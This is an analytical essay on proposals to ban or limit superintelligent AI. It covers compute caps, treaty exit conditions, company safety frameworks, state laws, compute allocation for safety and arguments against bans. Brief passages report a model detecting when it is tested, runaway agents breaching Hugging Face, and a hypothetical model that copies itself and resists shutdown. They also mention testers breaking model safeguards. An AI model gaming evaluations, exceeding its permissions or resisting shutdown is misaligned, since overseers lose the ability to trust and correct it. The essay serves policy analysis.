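Scher and colleagues proposed a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitoring of any group of more than 16 advanced chips. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second per chip, a realistic speed for the Nvidia chips they used as their standard, a cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the cap in about 29 days. Someone could hide a cluster of 16 chips in an ordinary building, but it would take about five years to reach the cap. A hundred such clusters working together could in principle reach it in under three weeks, though slow connections between them would lengthen that time. Inspectors would therefore also have to track sales and look for smuggling. American prosecutors have already brought cases over Nvidia chips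 smuggled to China.

The main weakness of a cap is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. In a paper on how such agreements might end, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better methods and data would keep AI improving even if the cap were lower than what companies now use. If a model needs C calculations today, the cap is L, and the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, then

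years until the model fits under the cap = ln(C/L) / ln g

If the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, which is close to what the research group Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024, a model that now needs 100 times the cap would fit under it in about four years. If AI systems speed up the research and the factor rises to 10, the same model would fit under the cap in two years.

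Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor much smaller machines. At one hundredth of the original cap, 16 chips could do a forbidden training run in 18 days, and many universities and small companies own that many chips. A cap would slow the research that undermines it, because people test new training methods by training models. But a lasting limit would probably have to restrict research as well, as Scher and colleagues proposed, and regulators would then face Joy's problem of deciding which knowledge to forbid.

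### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, hard to make and necessary for the most dangerous work. Large data centres, like enrichment plants, are hard to hide. The political problem is also similar, because each rival fears that if it stops, the other will keep working in secret.

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, so they can decide how much missing material should worry them. Nobody knows how many calculations superintelligence would take, and the number is probably falling every year. Unlike uranium, a trained model is a file that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Chips also have far more civilian uses than highly enriched uranium, and the same data centre can train a forbidden model one month and run a customer service program the next. A bomb test shakes the ground enough to be detected from another continent,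 but training a dangerous model produces no signal detectable at that distance.

Governments had seen what a nuclear bomb could do before they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke argues that they were so convinced of the danger that they were willing to accept inspections they would otherwise have considered expensive and intrusive. With superintelligence, governments would have to accept similar inspections before anyone had seen the danger.

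### What would have to happen before limits ended

Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly let a country leave when it thinks its interests are at risk. Omitting such conditions from a treaty on AI would be a serious gap, because countries that expect large benefits from the technology will want to know when they can have them.

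A good condition for relaxing the limits would be accurate, meaning it would be met only when the risk had fallen. It would also be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom to change course, and resemble conditions that have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first, but accurate conditions are usually harder to verify. Any condition also has to work when people are trying to cheat. AI companies would have billions of dollars at stake in passing a test, whether or not their systems were safe. Others might want to keep the limits even after the danger had passed.

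| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Companies prepare to race ahead on that date and lobby against renewal |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants the limits to stay causes an incident |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose membership is required refuses to join |
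| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Companies aim to pass the test instead of reducing the risk |

The ratings are Finke's. A period without incidents also says little about what would happen once developers could build more powerful systems.

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke considers asking for mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain harm, or for a full explanation of how it produces its answers. Many developers think such proof is out of reach. A treaty could instead require that paid testers fail to get harmful answers out of a powerful model. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours on a model's safeguards, and none broke through on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied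 on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

Finke's solution is to start the limits now and set the conditions later. A new organisation would spend five years working out what developers must show about catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes control. The parties would then have to agree on its conditions. If they could not, they could extend the limits by two years or end them.

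This arrangement favours any country that wants the limits to end, since it could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Under the 2025 statement, disagreement would instead keep the ban in force. Finke's version is probably easier for a sceptical government to sign, but it offers less protection if the danger is real.

### The four objections to bans

Reynolds objected to a ban on nanotechnology, arguing that nobody could define it well, that researchers could hide, that officials would burden honest people, and that a ban would have to be perfect.

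Definition is a serious problem for the American bill. AI systems already match skilled people at programming, mathematics, translation and many other tasks, which could well count as "a broad range". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, but a company that risked being dissolved would want more than a sponsor's assurance. Restricting the ban to systems that outperform the best people at almost everything would avoid this problem, but the ban might then apply too late.

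ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence more narrowly, but its rules on precursors reach much further. A model that becomes better at programming usually becomes better at finding security flaws too. If its hacking skill improved substantially, the draft would presume that the developer had created a substantial risk, although a court would still have to find that the developer acted unreasonably. The draft requires the rules to be proportionate and the government to publish its evidence for them. Their effect would depend largely on how officials used these powers.

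AI development is harder to hide than Reynolds expected nanotechnology work to be, at least while it requires large data centres. Whistleblowers would help expose it, and ControlAI's draft offers them secure channels and immunity. But every improvement in training methods makes hiding it easier. A developer could also steal an existing model and improve it, which takes far less computing power than starting from scratch.

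Controlling access to chips would make licensing harder for dishonest developers to evade, because a company that avoided the regulator would struggle to buy the chips it needed. But a new department would have to judge systems that its staff might not understand, and it would compete for experts with some of the richest companies in the world. The ban could also do harm by delaying useful systems, for example if the department took a year to approve a medical system that could save lives.

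The last objection depends on what a single violation could do. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could end human control everywhere, a ban that stopped 99 of 100 projects could only delay the danger, and a shortage of chips would slow the last project less each year as training became more efficient. Finke would let countries leave with four months' notice in case an outsider caught up, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took four months. The clause might persuade more countries to join, but one credible rumour of a secret project could lead them to invoke it and restart the race.

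### The British government, LeCun and rival states

Britain's government called Sobel's bill the wrong approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. A British ban would have little direct effect on companies that train their models in the United States or China. ControlAI accepts this and presents the bill as a first step towards a treaty. Sobel argues that the bill would force the government to confront the threat, and that delaying international talks makes the threat harder to control. He may be right that a country with a ban would negotiate with more credibility, although it might also have less to offer if its own AI companies had left.

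The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks such laws are premature. He opposed the pause proposed in 2023, and in 2024 he wrote that people should have at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control systems much smarter than people. He compared the worry to demanding rules for jet airliners in 1925. Engineers made airliners safe by building and improving them, and he expects AI to be made safe the same way. He would regulate the uses of AI but not research.

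Advocates reply that the comparison holds only if people survive the first failures. Investigators can learn from the wreckage of an airliner, but there might be nobody able to learn from the escape of a superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, argues that governments should not wait for another warning shot (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). AI has also advanced much faster since 2024 than LeCun's remark suggests, though this does not show that the next systems will be uncontrollable. If LeCun is right that superintelligence is far away, a ban on superintelligence alone would restrict almost no research for now. His objection is stronger against the rules on precursors, which would restrict research today.

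The fear of losing to China is the biggest obstacle to a ban in the United States. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so if American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies kept up their pace, China would be about five months ahead. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who has long called for an AI agency, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

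Supporters of a ban answer that nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control. This is a good reply to a government that shares their view of the danger, but one that expects to control its own superintelligence would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Sanders and Casar would therefore combine their ban with export controls and talks with other countries, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if others did the same. A law that took effect only once China had accepted matching limits would test those offers and address much of the fear of falling behind. However, neither the American pause nor the British ban depends on another country acting first.

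## Preparing for advanced AI without a general ban

Without a ban, governments and companies rely on narrower measures that let developers continue as long as they test for certain dangers and guard against them. The main measures are companies' own safety frameworks, state laws that require such frameworks, and releases that give defenders a new model before everyone else.

### Safety frameworks

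A safety framework is a developer's published plan for dealing with dangerous abilities. The company lists the abilities it worries about, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into secure networks or doing AI research without human help. It sets a capability threshold for each, tests new models against the thresholds, and promises specific protections for any model that crosses one. For example, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model OpenAI rates High, and during development for one it rates Critical. This approach lets people agree on a response before they know when the danger will arise.

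The promises have had some effect. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic told investors it had delayed releases and limited early access so that safety measures could keep pace. But a company does not necessarily stop when its model crosses a threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and still sells it to the public, so the model's safeguards matter a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model with those safeguards switched off and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The model broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

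Tests may also miss what a model can do. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A model that behaves differently in tests could stay below a threshold that it would cross in use.

Companies can also abandon their promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI broke the pledge. The company disbanded the research team in 2024. Anthropic had promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, partly because it saw little point in stopping while competitors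 went ahead.

### State laws, incident reports and audits

Three American states have turned some of these promises into legal duties. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

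California's law penalises a company for breaking its own framework but doesn't ensure that the framework is a good one. The company chooses the thresholds, and it can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The fines are also small compared with the revenue of a large AI company. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, based on the $50 billion a year that Fortune reported in December 2026.

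Incident reports can cover only what a company notices. Supporters of a ban cite the runaway OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside investigation found that about 700 agents took part, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, so even a 72-hour reporting deadline would have started late. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and that alarmed commentators exaggerated the agents' powers. If so, the breach is stronger evidence of careless preparation than it first appeared, and weaker evidence that AI is dangerous.

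Auditors can check only what companies record. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies promised the White House that independent auditors would assess their controls. Gan points out that the agreement sets no amount of computing power for safety research, and that companies do not yet keep the accounts an auditor would need to verify such an amount. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research computing goes to safety is based on approximate labels for a single week.

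### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was far better at hacking than earlier ones. The company gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. This is differential technology development on a scale of months, and the defensive tool is the same model that poses the risk.

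*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The selected defenders had about two months before the public got this restricted version, and perhaps seven months before competitors caught up.

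Two months may be enough to find flaws but not to repair them. *Welcome to April 20, 2026* (2026), a newsletter, reports that volunteers who maintain free software faced a "crazy" volume of bug reports. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos while eight European cyber agencies did not, which meant a private company was deciding which governments could prepare first.

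Later events suggest that a short lead can still be useful. In October, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the emergency fixes came out, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers.

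No company can guarantee defenders a lead, because competitors make their own decisions. According to The Next Web (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor. Moonshot let anyone download the model in November, so nobody could restrict who used it after that.

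### Burnham's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose government had rejected Sobel's bill, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

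Human control is easy to endorse, and 22 countries did so in September without agreeing to stop anything. The independent checks would matter most, because the Biological Weapons Convention showed that a promise may mean little without them. The proposal does not yet specify who would do the checking or what would happen to a company that failed. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, 2026). Britain could therefore wait years for other countries before adopting rules it could adopt alone.

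### How much computing power should go to safety

Jones asks how much of its income society should spend on reducing AI risk. Gan asks how a leading company should divide its computing power, and whether the computing power for extra safety research should be taken from serving customers or from research that makes AI more capable.

The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate programming and ends when it outperforms the best experts. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger. At any moment

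hazard = (danger from using the current model + danger from gaining new abilities) × e<sup>−S</sup>

If H is the total hazard over the period, the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>.

In the baseline, capability research gets 50 per cent of computing power, safety 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. The period lasts 18 months, and computing power doubles every six months. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan takes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as a scenario, not an estimate. A regulator then minimises the risk without cutting customers' service by more than 11.5 per cent during the period or delaying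 any advance by more than a year.

| Division of computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with 5 per cent for safety | 75% |
| A constant 14.8 per cent for safety, with the extra taken from customers | 58% |
| The same cost to customers, but with most safety work done early | 51% |

The best plan of this kind first devotes more than a third of computing power to safety, then returns to 5 per cent halfway through the gains in capability. Early safety work is worth more than later work because it reduces all the danger that follows. If the baseline risk is 25 per cent, the plan cuts it to 14 per cent, and total hazard falls by about half.

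When capability research takes more than about 64 per cent of computing power, what is needed for extra safety work should come from that research rather than from customers, because slowing the research a little causes very little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own use as well as research, but it suggests that Anthropic should slow its capability research before rationing customers further.

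A regulator would have to choose before knowing how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities and selects the fixed division whose largest regret across them is smallest. Regret is the extra risk compared with the best choice the regulator could have made with full knowledge. It is at most 0.28 percentage points in the ten cases where safety research does not also make AI more capable, but can reach 5.9 points at the main budget when it does.

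The division chosen for its low regret can still leave a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe if danger continues after the 18 months. The baseline assumes that the danger ends, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. It also assumes that safety research works well enough for a year's pause at the start to cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The calculation is much more useful for deciding when to do safety work and where to find the computing power than for predicting how safe the result would be.

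### How governments could lose the option to stop

Governments may rely on these measures because they believe they can always impose a halt later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways they could lose that ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the paper uses the training limits in the institute's draft treaty as the restraint that governments might one day want.

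| What goes wrong | How it weakens a halt | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | | |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Smuggled, stockpiled or military chips escape inspection | With difficulty |
| Governments lose track of new chips | Production spreads beyond a few factories | With difficulty |
| Developers defeat the monitoring | Rivals no longer trust the inspections | Yes |
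| **Limits on training** | | |
| Training spreads across small sites | Each site is too small to need monitoring | With difficulty |
| Training becomes more efficient | Dangerous models fit under the limit | Almost impossible |
| New methods need less training | Models gain ability from longer running times or new designs | Almost impossible |
| Limits on research fail | Researchers keep weakening the cap | With difficulty |
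| **Dangerous models** | | |
| Someone trains one | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases or steals one | Many people can run it | Almost impossible |
| A self-sustaining one gets loose | It copies itself and resists shutdown | Almost impossible |
| **Politics** | | |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters and businesses oppose a halt | With difficulty |
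| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against limits | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | Rivals cannot trust one another | Yes |
| Nobody will enforce the rules | Violators expect no punishment | Yes |
| Power spreads or war breaks out | The United States and China can no longer lead an agreement | With difficulty |

The problems make one another worse. For example, untracked chips matter more once training can spread across many small sites. The most important threshold is the training of a dangerous model, which for Barnett includes models that could help build a more dangerous successor. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. Once a dangerous model has been trained, governments would have to watch small machines everywhere instead of a few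 large data centres.

By some estimates, training becomes as much as 60 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 100 times the compute the limit allows would fit under the limit after little more than a year.

Barnett sees no reliable way for a government to know that it is about to pass a point of no return, so he recommends acting early, with measures that would not halt AI development. Governments could record where advanced chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. They could also keep chip production concentrated, pay for better monitoring methods, require companies to report dangerous abilities, and start exchanging information with rivals.

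A government that currently opposes a halt to AI development can still have good reason to prepare for one, and the value of keeping that option can be estimated. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will want a halt within a few years, and that a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Keeping a halt possible would then reduce the risk by half a percentage point on average. If the preparations had only a one-in-five chance of being what made a halt possible, the average reduction would be 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley valued at $646 billion for Americans alone.

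In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to AI company employees who want governments to pace development. They also look for measures worth taking under uncertainty. But preparation can itself do harm. Renting chips instead of owning them gives a few cloud companies more power over everyone else, and chips that report their location give governments a new means of surveillance.

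### Whether preparation gives cover to a race

Supporters of a ban object that preparation lets companies and governments look responsible while they race to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum provide much of this argument, although they want international cooperation and leave open how strict the limits should be. They argue that a country harms itself by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task.

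Much safety research measures how dangerous a model is, which helps only if someone will stop development when the result is bad. Competition makes stopping harder, as Anthropic's dropped promise suggests. Racing also leaves less time for safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for that work before a more powerful one replaces it.

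Making AI obey its owners would not remove all the danger either. The owners might misuse it, or a rival might start a war to stop them from getting it. AI that could locate nuclear submarines, for instance, might make a first strike look possible. People might also gradually hand so much power to AI systems that they could not take it back. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time, and better AI cannot speed them up much.

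Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain lasting dominance, since rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. They model the choice as a game. The table gives one country's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3, still 3 | 0, still 0 |
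| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. With the revised ones, it gains nothing if the rival holds back but is still better if the rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race, unless holding back made the rival less likely to do so. Let q be the chance that the rival races if the country races, and p the chance if it holds back. Holding back is better when

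3(1 − p) > 3 − 2q, or p < 2q/3

If the rival would race 90 per cent of the time when the other side races, restraint is the better choice only if it lowers that chance to below 60 per cent. The exact threshold is just an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean only the order of the payoffs to matter. But it shows how much their case depends on influencing the rival, which they hope to do through inspections, sanctions and shared safety work. They also consider threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, but think these would work only for a time and could lead to war.

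In 2025 they thought no real race had begun, because governments were investing little, researchers moved freely between countries and many leading models were free to download. That view is harder to defend after President Trump's speech to the United Nations, which Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes as presenting the race in the most blatant terms. But some openness remains, since Chinese companies still give away strong models.

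The charge of giving cover is fair against a framework that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. It is weaker against chip tracking, which a ban would also need. Slowing down is not always safer. In Gan's model, it increases risk if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as the baseline assumes, because the extra months spent with dangerous models then add more risk than the extra learning removes.

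### AI as normal technology

Other critics think a focus on stopping superintelligence leads to the wrong preparations. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because companies need time to turn new methods into products and people need time to change how they work. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea.

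They recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is more resilient, whoever launches the attack. Their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is a brittle strategy because it depends on a single chokepoint. They think governments neglect resilience because it requires better ordinary policymaking, and rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify. They warn that continued neglect may force governments to take extraordinary measures that work less well.

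Their view of slow change has held up fairly well in the economy. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. American output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task.

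Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations about AI's abilities look less secure. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. That prediction has not failed, but the gap has nearly closed. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier.

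Slow adoption also gives little protection against hackers, because criminals don't need the approvals that can delay new software at a hospital for years. The result at the UK AI Security Institute therefore matters even if most businesses are slow to use AI. Resilience is still a good response, and AI can help with it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, a kind of work that once took experts years.

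The largest disagreement is about AI that improves AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework applies unless there is a break with the past, for example through such self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects such a break within two to ten years. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, adds that a gradual start would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

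Recent evidence on whether AI could enter a loop of self-improvement is mixed. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on eight AI research tasks, and that this efficiency had doubled about every three months. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that one measure of OpenAI's progress had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. But Epoch AI found that models doing its research tasks relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These results make a self-improvement loop more plausible than it was in 2025, but they do not show that one has begun or how far it would go.

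### Disputes about facts and about acceptable risk

Most of these disagreements are about what will happen and why. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk from AI, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and they may leave their values unstated, although the researchers tried to recover unstated premises.

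Evidence could in principle settle whether AI research will keep accelerating, whether a rival would accept inspections, whether safety research works as well as Gan assumes, and how quickly dangerous training will become possible on small machines. Some of the answers may come too late to use, so Barnett would act without waiting for them.

People who accepted the same forecasts would still disagree on other questions, such as whether it is worse to regulate AI too strictly or too loosely. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, strict controls will have delayed useful products and concentrated power for little benefit. If it does not, governments that relied on ordinary regulation may be unable to correct their mistake.

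People also differ over how much danger is tolerable. Suppose Gan's more hopeful result, a 14 per cent risk of losing control of AI, were exactly right, and that losing control would kill everyone. The expected death toll would then be about 1.1 billion, as many people as die from all causes in roughly 19 years. By Baum's reasoning, a seriously ill person might accept that risk and a healthy one refuse it.
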